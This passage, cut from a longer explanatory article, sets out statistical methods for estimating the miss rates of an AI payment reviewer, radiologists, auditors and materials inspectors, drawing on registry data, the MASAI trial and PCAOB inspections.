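| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 39% |

Confidence rises, peaks at about 200 cases, and then falls, even though the reviewer has missed nothing. A long run without a miss can mean that the reviewer is extremely good or that the cases are all alike. The bank's prior gives almost no weight to a miss rate near zero, so the first explanation becomes less plausible as the run gets longer, whereas the second explains a run of any length equally well.

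This is a worst case, and it depends on the prior. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the gap is much smaller if the assessor allows some chance that the system never fails. That assumption may suit a simple program, but it is hard to justify for an AI reviewer. The bank can't remove the doubt by running more orders of the same kind. It needs evidence that the orders differ, for example in their authors, forgery methods and suppliers.

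Salako and Zhao give two reasons why an unreliable system might pass test after test. The cases may be too easy, or the check that judges the results may be wrong, so that failures go undetected.

### Errors in the reference standard

Suppose the bank uses an AI model to label a year's orders, and the model labels only 80 of the 100 defective ones as defective. The reviewer blocks those 80 and approves the other 20, which the model had labelled sound. The test records 80 catches and no misses, so the measured miss rate is 0% although the true rate is 20%.

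Let *s* be the share of defects that the reference standard finds, *m*₁ the reviewer's miss rate on those, and *m*₂ its miss rate on the rest. Then

true miss rate = *s* × *m*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *m*₂

The test measures only *m*₁. If the reviewer catches the defects that the reference standard misses as often as it catches the others, the measured rate is correct, however many the standard misses. If the reviewer catches none of those defects, the standard must find more than 99% of all defects before the bank can certify a 1% miss rate. Labelling more orders with the same model doesn't help.

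Labelling mistakes in the other direction, where sound orders are marked as defective, make a reviewer look worse than it is. If the labelling model finds all 100 defects but also marks one sound order in 1,000 as defective, it adds about 1,000 false defects to the 100 real ones. A perfect reviewer would approve all the false ones and appear to miss 91% of the defects. Some of the misses in Dong's study may be due to wrong labels like these. Three families of AI auditor all failed to flag 57 of the 110 programs, and two AI raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do. In a separate experiment, Dong's auditor objected to 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be clean, and eight of the objections turned out to be right.

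If testers recheck only the cases where the reviewer and the reference standard disagree, every correction lowers the measured miss rate, because either a supposed miss turns out to be a sound order or a supposed false alarm turns out to be a catch. They never recheck the 20 orders that both models approved. Finding those requires checking a random sample of orders on which the two agree, which is as hard as searching the approved pile.

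### AI judges that share errors

Evidence suggests that AI judges often make the same mistakes as the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

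A judge from another company may still share the reviewer's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, so when one was wrong, another was wrong roughly 60% of the time. If the bank's labelling model overlooked 8% of defects and its reviewer missed 60% of those, the test would leave out 4.8 percentage points of the miss rate. Picking the better answer is a different task from spotting a forged invoice, so the bank would have to measure how often its own two models miss the same defects.

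Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between these leading models and smaller, downloadable ones, with a correlation of 0.07. But the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time, which makes them poor labellers. Using a different type of AI judge does not necessarily help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial "decision model" called Jev.

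Estimating a labelling model's error rate from how often it contradicts itself can also mislead, because a model that repeats the same mistake looks reliable. Zhang and Martinez tested the standard version of this method, which assumes that repeated judgments are independent. Its 95% interval for the share of wrong answers accepted did not contain the value calculated from human labels in any of 42 combinations of model, instructions and test set.

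A check that works in a different way is more promising. Dong compared an AI auditor with fixed rules written from the documentation, on 140 data tables with planted faults. The rules caught 92 tables and the auditor caught 65. Both caught 45 of the same tables, close to the 43 expected if their catches were unrelated. For payments, calling the supplier on a known number is such a check, because it doesn't rely on the documents that may have misled the reviewer.

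### Looking at the results too often

Even with independent cases and correct labels, a bound can fail if the tester decides when to stop based on the results. For a reviewer with a 1% miss rate, extending the 299-case test once after a miss raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions to 628 and 773 cases raise it to about 10.7%, and a tester who kept extending the test without limit would eventually certify this reviewer. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only when the number of cases is chosen in advance.

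The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases, the number of misses allowed and the stopping rule in advance. Alternatively, the tester can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with 95% confidence. This allows the tester to check the results after every case and stop at any time.

One way to build such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the reviewer is better than 1%. Suppose the gambler expects a miss rate of 0.2%. Each catch multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%, and each miss multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, a loss of 80%. If the true miss rate is 1%, these gains and losses cancel on average, and if it is higher the gambler loses. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, says that the chance of ever reaching €20 is then at most one in 20. The bank can certify the reviewer as soon as the gambler has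 €20:

| Misses so far | Cases for a 1% bound, fixed plan | Cases for a 1% bound, looking at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

Being able to stop at any time takes about a quarter more cases. The bank has to choose the 0.2% before the test begins. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound the chance of kinds of failure that testers haven't yet seen. *CELEUS* (2026) uses related betting methods to evaluate language models.

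Other bounds that stay valid no matter when testing stops are far too loose for rare misses. Bounding the miss rate at 1% takes about 32,300 clean cases with the formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), and about 139,000 with the simple construction in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). Both allow for the random variation that a failure rate near 50% would produce, which is much more than a 1% miss rate produces.

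Bayesians hold that the stopping rule doesn't matter. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it stays valid whatever made the tester stop, provided that nobody picks cases in response to earlier results and the model doesn't change during the test. One miss in 473 cases does give the same posterior whether the tester planned 473 cases or reached that number by extending a shorter test. But the posterior doesn't limit how often testers who keep extending their tests will certify a reviewer that narrowly fails the target. A bank that relies on a developer's certificate needs that limit, because the developer decides when to stop.

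### Choosing and tuning on the test set

Choosing among several reviewers has a similar effect. Suppose ten candidates all have a true miss rate of 3%, and the bank tries each on 100 defective orders. If their misses are independent, there is an 89% chance that the best-scoring candidate will appear to miss 1% or less. Candidates built on the same model tend to miss the same orders, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

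The bank can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the ten candidates, so that each needs 528 clean cases instead of 299. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies a refined version of this correction to every comparison, including any a user might prefer to leave out. Or the bank can choose the winner on one set of orders, then certify it on 299 fresh ones.

Tuning on the test set does more damage, because it fits the reviewer to those cases. If the reviewer misses three of 299 orders and the developer's fixes help only with those three, the upper bound on its miss rate for new orders is still 2.6%, even when a second run on the same 299 orders has no misses.

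Apollo Research's retest of Anthropic's auto mode shows how a fresh set of attacks helps. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier. Among the attacks Apollo had held back, auto mode caught about half of those it used to miss and missed about 2% of those it used to catch. If it started at 12% on this set too, it ended at nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

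Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such test sets and that developers register their plans before testing. The registration also has to be verifiable. Dong registered most of the auditor studies in advance, but admits that one analysis was registered a day after the result was known, in a document that claimed the result was still unknown.

Even with a fresh set for every attempt, each attempt gives a reviewer that misses too many errors another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5% over five attempts, the bank can allow 1% for each, which takes 459 defective orders with no misses every time. Five attempts would then use 2,295 defective orders, as many as the bank sees in 23 years.

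## How radiologists' miss rates are estimated

A radiologist has much less test material than a bank that receives 100 defective orders a year. In breast screening, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms, about six in 1,000 of whom have breast cancer. A radiologist who suspects cancer *recalls* the woman for more tests, much as a reviewer blocks an order. Otherwise, the radiologist reports the mammogram as normal. Doctors can't take a biopsy from every woman with a normal result, so researchers wait to see which of these women are later diagnosed with cancer.

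### Following women through a cancer registry

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a network of American mammography registries, has published performance figures since 2006. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, describe how it obtains them:

1. Collect all screening mammograms from the participating clinics, with the radiologist's first verdict on each.
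2. Link each woman's record to the state or regional cancer registry and to pathology databases.
3. Look for a diagnosis of breast cancer within 12 months of the mammogram and before the next screening.
4. Count a recall followed by a diagnosis as a catch, and a normal result followed by a diagnosis as a miss.
5. Divide the misses by the catches and misses together.

Some registries need up to three years to complete their records, so the 2023 figures stop at mammograms from 2018. They cover 525 radiologists and two techniques, ordinary digital mammography and tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image:

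| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,843,591 | 458,175 |
| Followed by a cancer diagnosis | 11,212 | 3,018 |
| Missed | 1,390 | 380 |
| Miss rate (two-sided 95% interval) | 12.4% (11.2% to 13.7%) | 12.6% (10.6% to 14.8%) |
| False alarm rate | 9.8% | 7.8% |

American radiologists therefore miss about one cancer in eight by this measure. The intervals allow for correlation between related cases, such as mammograms read by the same radiologist. For digital mammography, this makes the interval about twice as wide as it would be for independent cases, so the 11,212 cancers give roughly as much information as 2,700 independent ones.

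The BCSC also publishes a "false-negative rate" of 0.8 per 1,000 examinations. This differs from the miss rate, which is the share of cancers that were missed.

In spring 2026 the consortium extended its figures to cover 3,693,799 examinations from 2011 to 2021. According to BCSC's *Performance Measures*, 94.3% of the 140 radiologists with enough tomosynthesis cases met the experts' standard for acceptable sensitivity, a miss rate below 25%.

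Most American clinics have no miss-rate figures of their own. Federal rules require them to follow up only the mammograms they judged suspicious, as BCSC's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography* explains. A clinic that does only this doesn't check the mammograms it cleared, so it has the same verification bias as a bank that investigates only the orders it blocked.

### What follow-up counts wrongly

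Some of the cancers that count as misses were not visible when the radiologist looked. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, reviewed the mammograms of 158 Dutch women with *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds. They concluded that screening missed 26% of these cancers because of a reader's mistake or a technical fault. Another 16% didn't show on a mammogram even at diagnosis. The other 58% were obvious by then, but the earlier mammogram had shown nothing suspicious. Counting those as misses would be like the bank recording a miss because an honest supplier turned to fraud the year after the payment.

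Follow-up also leaves out real misses. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer and a colleague finds it at the next screening 13 months later, the colleague is credited with a detection, but the first radiologist's miss isn't counted. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) included some mammograms of this kind in an experiment. Radiologists had reported them as normal one or two years before screening found the cancer, although the tumour was visible in hindsight.

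If a radiologist recalls a woman, further tests wrongly clear her, and her cancer surfaces within the year, the recall can still count as a catch. CancerNetwork's *Research Suggests Mammography Screening Performance Metrics Be Based on Final Assessment* reports that counting such cases as failures adds 0.29 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations among high-risk women with extremely dense breasts. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a harmless spot in her healthy breast can also get credit for a cancer in the other breast, because clinics often record only one assessment per woman.

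These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows their net effect. The 12% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of visible cancers that radiologists overlook.

The estimate also depends on the length of follow-up. A longer period reveals more of the cancers that radiologists missed, but it also adds more that weren't there at the time of screening. *Performance indicator 6b*, from the Australian government's health statistics agency (AIHW), gives the national programme's sensitivity at both 12 and 24 months.

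### One radiologist's record

Across both techniques, the BCSC found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations. A radiologist who reads 1,300 mammograms a year therefore sees about eight cancers and, with an average miss rate, misses one. Many see fewer. Yee reports in *Reading volume affects mammography performance* that the American minimum is fewer than 500 readings a year, which would mean about three cancers.

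This is what the exact method gives for a radiologist who misses one cancer in eight:

| Record | Cancers | Missed | Miss rate (two-sided 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 | 1 | 12.5% (0.3% to 53%) |
| Three years | 24 | 3 | 12.5% (2.7% to 32%) |
| Ten years | 80 | 10 | 12.5% (6% to 22%) |

Three years of records aren't enough to tell whether this radiologist is within the experts' limit of 25%. Ten years are enough, but the radiologist may have become better or worse in that time.

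Judging radiologists by a single year's results would depend largely on chance. An average radiologist who sees eight cancers in a year has a 26% chance of missing two or more, which is outside the acceptable range. A radiologist whose true miss rate is 25% has a 37% chance of missing at most one and appearing acceptable.

The BCSC avoids the most extreme cases of this by leaving out radiologists with few cancers. For tomosynthesis, only 73 of the 525 radiologists had the ten detected cancers it requires. Even with more cases, chance accounts for much of the difference between radiologists. BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate* covers 104 radiologists from 2007 to 2013 who each had at least 30 cancers, and about 70 on average. The middle 80% had miss rates between 6% and 19%. If all of them had a true miss rate of 13%, chance alone would spread the middle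 80% from about 8% to 18%. The true rates probably have a standard deviation of only about three percentage points.

Pooling works because these chance errors largely cancel out across hundreds of radiologists. A woman who doesn't know who will read her mammogram can use the pooled rate to estimate how likely these clinics are to miss a cancer, but she can't use it to conclude that a particular radiologist is safe.

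The distribution of miss rates across radiologists can serve as the prior for an individual's rate. Suppose true miss rates average 12.5% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and a radiologist misses three of eight cancers in a year. The observed miss rate is 38%, but the posterior mean is only about 14%, because eight cases are too few to outweigh the pooled data.

By contrast, one version of an AI reviewer handles all of the bank's orders, so all 100 defective orders a year go into a single record. But the bank has no other reviewers whose errors would average out with the AI's, so a blind spot for one kind of order affects every order of that kind.

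### What other checks measure

Clinics rarely have the registry links this method needs or the patience to wait for its results, so they also use quicker checks, each of which measures something other than the miss rate.

In *double reading*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so a clinic can count how often one of them overlooked a cancer that the other found. For *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) had two radiologists and two radiographers (the staff who take the images) read 106,093 mammograms. But adding readers can't reveal a cancer that all of them miss. The German programme uses double reading and still detects only 70% to 72% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Capture–recapture could estimate how many cancers all the readers miss only if their misses were unrelated.

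In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme, a radiologist who is already comparing a new scan with an older one also grades the colleague's report on the older one. This measures how often radiologists disagree, and only for patients who came back. It can reveal little about misses when disease is rare, as in screening mammography. Suppose a colleague who would spot any missed cancer rereads 300 of a radiologist's mammograms and finds none. By the rule of three, the radiologist missed a cancer in at most 1% of mammograms, but only 0.6% of women have cancer. A radiologist who missed every cancer would pass this check about 15% of the time.

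Reviewers can also go back to the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, as Peeters and colleagues did. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had two experienced radiologists sort 429 Swedish cases into those with no signs of cancer, those with minimal signs and those that the first readers should have caught. This separates mistakes from cancers nobody could have seen, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because the sample leaves out the cancers that the first readers caught. The results also depend on whether the reviewers know about the later cancer, which partly explains why the estimates that Evans and colleagues cite range from 10% to 35%.

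A *test set* avoids the wait. Its organizers collect mammograms with known outcomes, include far more cancers than a clinic would see, and have every radiologist read the same cases. In Britain, screening readers assess themselves each year on test sets from a scheme called PERFORMS. A radiologist can see more cancers in an afternoon than in a year of practice, and gets the results at once. The score measures only performance on those cases under test conditions.

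### Whether test results predict practice

Radiologists who do well on a test don't reliably do well in the clinic. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of the radiologists later read a fifth set. The researchers then measured the correlation between the radiologists' rankings on the test and their rankings in practice, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship.

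Over all five sets, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.15, which could be due to chance. It was 0.46 on the sets with 15 cancers, most of them hard to see, and close to zero on the sets with 30. Obvious cancers probably don't help distinguish between readers, because almost everyone finds them. In an earlier British study of 39 readers, summarized by Miglioretti and colleagues, correlations between several PERFORMS measures and performance in practice ranged from 0.29 to 0.41.

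The tests may be better than these figures suggest. The clinical records in the American study were unreliable because the 58 radiologists with enough cases averaged only 26 cancers in three years. With 26 cancers, chance moves a miss rate by six or seven percentage points, about twice the real differences between radiologists. Even a perfect test of each radiologist's skill would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the clinical record, so a weak correlation can't show whether a test is good or bad. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, no study had directly tested whether such sets can identify the radiologists who need more training.

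Experiments that compare readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory avoid part of this problem. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists go to a laboratory to reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others. Cancers were far more common in these sets than in ordinary screening. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance had varied less from one radiologist to another there.

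Evans and colleagues found the opposite for misses. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Each had a fictitious name and patient number, and the radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything unusual. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers:

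| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. Evans and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to call something a cancer when cancers are rare. The lower false alarm rate in the clinic fits this explanation, although that difference could be due to chance.

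Cancers were more common in the laboratory than in the clinic, but the laboratory readers also knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues could not separate the effects of these two differences, because filling a real clinic with cancers would reveal the experiment, and recreating 1% prevalence in a laboratory would take thousands of normal mammograms. Other experiments isolate the effect of rarity. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

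In a study by Miglioretti and colleagues, radiologists found 72% to 83% of the cancers in each test set, about the same as the 73% to 83% that other radiologists had found in the clinic among the same cancers. Depending on the cases and the setting, a test can make radiologists look better than they do in the clinic, worse, or about the same, and there is no standard correction.

An AI reviewer that judges each order separately has no information about the orders that came before, so the rarity of forgeries alone shouldn't raise its miss rate. A human clerk who checks its approvals may well miss more forgeries when they are rare, as the radiologists did with their rare cases. If the bank tests that clerk on a pile where half the orders are forged, it should expect the clerk to miss a larger share in real work.

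Planting cases in real work is the more realistic test, and Evans and colleagues suggest making it routine. But measuring one radiologist this way takes a long time. Fifty cancers shared among 14 radiologists came to fewer than four each, and at that rate one radiologist would need more than ten years to see 50.

### AI readers and the MASAI trial

Interval cancers are also the standard test for AI readers. The largest such test is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two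 read those scored 10.

The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of interval cancers follow from the published rates:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate (two-sided 95% interval) | 19.5% (15.8% to 23.6%) | 26.2% (21.7% to 31.1%) |
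| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support is not much worse than double reading. Its protocol allowed the rate of interval cancers to be up to 20% higher with AI support. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support met that limit.

The MASAI result doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. Interval cancers are so rare that there were only about 175 among the more than 100,000 women in the trial. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

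Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in miss rates, but the comparison probably leaves out many missed cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives the detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Screening with AI support found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer surfaced afterwards. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably had counterparts in the other group that double reading missed and that didn't surface during follow-up.

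If so, double reading missed about 37% of the cancers that AI-supported screening and follow-up can reveal, rather than 26%. The 37% figure is rough because the ratio between the two detection rates could be anywhere from 1.09 to 1.51. It also excludes cancers that neither method would have found. Still, it gives some idea of how many misses follow-up can fail to reveal, even in a country with good records.

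The Swedish miss rates aren't comparable to the much lower American rate of 12%. Follow-up in MASAI lasted up to two years instead of one, and the American radiologists raised about six times as many false alarms with digital mammography.

The MASAI results also don't give a miss rate for the AI program itself. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the 19.5% is the miss rate of the program and the radiologists combined. A bank that let its AI reviewer approve orders without a clerk could not rely on a result like this. The AI group had about 420 known cancers, which would have been enough to support a 1% bound if the readers had missed none, but they missed about 82.

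When these results appeared in early 2026, MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening that had reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Two other prospective studies compared cancer detection with and without AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000. These comparisons show which method misses fewer cancers, but not how many cancers both miss.

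Tests on cancers that screening has already found can also exaggerate progress. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with the newer 2.1. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had caught, up from 87.1% with the old version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which those radiologists had not caught, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

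## How auditors' and inspectors' miss rates are estimated

An auditor reviews a company's accounts and usually approves them. A miss is approving accounts that contain a *material misstatement*, an error large enough to mislead investors. Nobody publishes a miss rate for auditors, because outsiders can't see the catches or most of the misses. When an auditor finds a serious error, the company normally corrects it before publishing the accounts. When the auditor overlooks one, it may never be discovered, and there is no equivalent of a cancer registry to check later. Regulators measure the quality of the auditor's work instead.

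### What audit inspections count

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examines some audits of listed companies every year. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Select the audits. Of KPMG's 64 in 2025, inspectors picked 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics picked four.
2. Review part of each audit, generally the most complex or risky areas.
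3. Decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.
4. If it did not, list the audit as deficient in Part I.A of the public report.

In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits from each of the "Big Four" firms. Eight of KPMG's were deficient. *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (PCAOB, 2026) lists six deficient audits, and *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (PCAOB, 2026) lists three, down from 18 a year earlier. Deloitte also had three (PCAOB, 2026). *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026) puts the combined deficiency rate at 8%, compared with 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

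None of these percentages is a miss rate, because an audit is deficient when it has too little evidence behind it, even if the accounts are correct. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are correct, because they have only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, not direct access to its managers or books. The bank would be in the same position if its examiners read the AI reviewer's reasons for approving each order but never called the supplier. They would object to thin reasons even when the order was sound, and might accept a forgery if the reasons were convincing.

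A few deficiencies lead to a confirmed miss. The PCAOB's 2024 inspections of the Big Four found 50 deficient audits, and at least two of the companies involved, one audited by EY and one by PwC, restated their accounts in connection with the inspection. In the 2025 round, a company whose PwC audit was under inspection also restated its accounts, but the PCAOB says the reasons were unrelated to its review.

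### Audits chosen for risk

The percentages also don't describe audits in general, because inspectors look for trouble. Adding up the four firms' reports shows how much this matters:

| Inspection year | Deficient, chosen for risk | Deficient, chosen at random or by topic | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 59 of 230 (26%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 50 of 255 (20%) |
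| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

The PCAOB warns that the audits it selects are not representative of a firm's audits, and it does not publish each audit's chance of selection. If it did, a reader could weight the results as the bank weights an uneven sample of its approved orders.

The audits that inspectors selected at random come closest to a random sample of approved audits. Inspectors selected 48 this way in 2025, and at most one was deficient. Three firms had no deficient audits among theirs, and PwC's one deficient audit outside the risk-based group was selected either at random or by topic. One deficient audit in 48 gives an upper bound of 9.5%, so nearly one in ten Big Four audits could still have lacked the evidence it needed in the areas that inspectors examine.

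Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) grades audits rather than passing or failing them. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspections. It found that 79% of the audits needed no more than limited improvements and three needed significant ones, down from ten the year before. Results were good or nearly good for 83% of audits at the six largest firms and 46% at the others, though the second figure represents only six of 13 audits.

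This year the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms to get a more representative picture. It found no significant difference in quality between these and the high-risk audits, whereas the American inspectors found far more deficiencies in the audits they had chosen for risk. The regulators use different standards and select audits differently, so the results don't contradict each other. But the comparison is one more reason for a bank not to audit only the orders it considers risky.

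International figures are no easier to interpret. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding in 2025. The share fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 and then rose again, while the Big Four's American results were improving.

### When the inspector changes

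A falling deficiency rate can mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that leniency explains the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. It puts the probability that the fall was due to chance at one in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%.

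The post's case against the regulator is circumstantial. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms may challenge findings in draft reports. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, whereas the new ones were dated up to nine weeks apart, which would be consistent with negotiations over some of them. The post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. Ho and Flook report that EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

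The published counts could have fallen because audits improved or because inspectors recorded fewer of the deficiencies. Even if audits were no better, the rate would fall from 20% to 8% if inspectors recorded only two in five of the deficiencies they would have recorded before. The PCAOB could find out which happened by giving current inspectors some of the previous year's files without the earlier findings. A bank that has clerks grade its reviewer's work should run the same kind of check regularly, since the clerks may become more lenient as they come to trust the reviewer.

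### Misses that surface later

Restatements and discovered frauds give only a minimum count of the misstatements auditors missed, because nobody can count the ones that haven't surfaced. One such fraud was at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved those accounts for years.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how many corporate frauds stay hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that collapsed in 2002. After the collapse, new auditors, investors and the press scrutinized these companies unusually closely. If they exposed nearly all the frauds, the rate of discovery there shows how many frauds other companies were probably hiding. The comparison suggests that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light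 in normal times, or even fewer if the scrutiny missed some.

On that estimate, only about one in three frauds is known. This doesn't give a miss rate for auditors, because it leaves out the frauds they stopped before publication. A regulator can't measure the rate by planting defects either, because investors would rely on the false figures. The bank can measure its reviewer's miss rate more easily, because it has a record of every order the reviewer blocked and can stop payment on a planted order.

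### Audit sampling and the factor of 3.0

Auditors calculate upper bounds on the error in a client's accounts, but not on their own misses. In the method they use, called *monetary unit sampling*, they treat each euro in an account as a separate item, draw euros at random, and check the whole invoice or payment each one belongs to. A €50,000 payment is therefore fifty times as likely to be selected as a €1,000 payment.

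Suppose the bank's approved orders for the year total €500 million, and its auditors want to show that no more than €5 million of this went out wrongly. For 95% confidence with no errors in the sample, they use a factor of 3.0, the 3 in the rule of three:

sample size = 3.0 × €500 million / €5 million = 300

Auditors pick a random starting point and then select every 1,666,667th euro. If all 300 sampled payments are correct, the upper bound on the wrongly paid amount is 3.0 times this interval, or €5 million.

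Now suppose one of the sampled euros belongs to a payment of €10,000 that should have been €6,000. The payment is 40% wrong, so it counts as 0.4 of an error. A complete error would raise the factor from 3.0 to 4.7, and this one raises it by 40% of the difference, to about 3.7. The upper bound becomes €6.2 million, and the auditors can no longer support the €5 million claim. An overpayment of €4,000 adds over €1 million to the bound because each sampled euro represents 1.67 million others.

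This method helps the bank because it can't skip a very large payment. With 3,000 sampled euros, the interval is about €167,000, so the sample includes every payment of at least that size. A plain random sample of 3,000 orders would have only a 0.3% chance of including any particular one of these payments. The directors who worry about the ten largest defective orders a year should therefore audit by value.

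Many small forgeries can still go undetected. If all 3,000 sampled payments are correct, the upper bound on the wrongly paid amount is €500,000, which could still be 1,000 forged orders of €500 each. Something missing from the account, such as an unrecorded debt, can't be sampled because it has no recorded euros to select. And if the sample includes a forged invoice that the auditor accepts, the calculation counts it as correct.

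The dispute over priors also arises in auditing. Auditors who have tested a company's internal controls and found them reliable may accept less confidence from the sample. At 63% confidence the factor is 1.0, which reduces the sample from 300 to 100. The smaller sample is adequate only if the controls are reliable. In one Deloitte audit, the PCAOB found that the firm had relied on controls without testing any that covered the accuracy of certain prices, and that its revenue sample was therefore too small.

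### Trials on specimens with known flaws

Miss rates are much easier to estimate for materials inspectors than for auditors, because a laboratory can supply the defective cases. In a *probability-of-detection* trial, technicians prepare metal parts with cracks of known size, mix in parts without cracks, and have inspectors examine them with the equipment and procedure used in real inspections. The miss rate is one minus the probability of detection.

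A long-standing rule in aerospace requires an inspector to find 29 cracks out of 29. If the true probability of detection were 90%, this would happen with probability

0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

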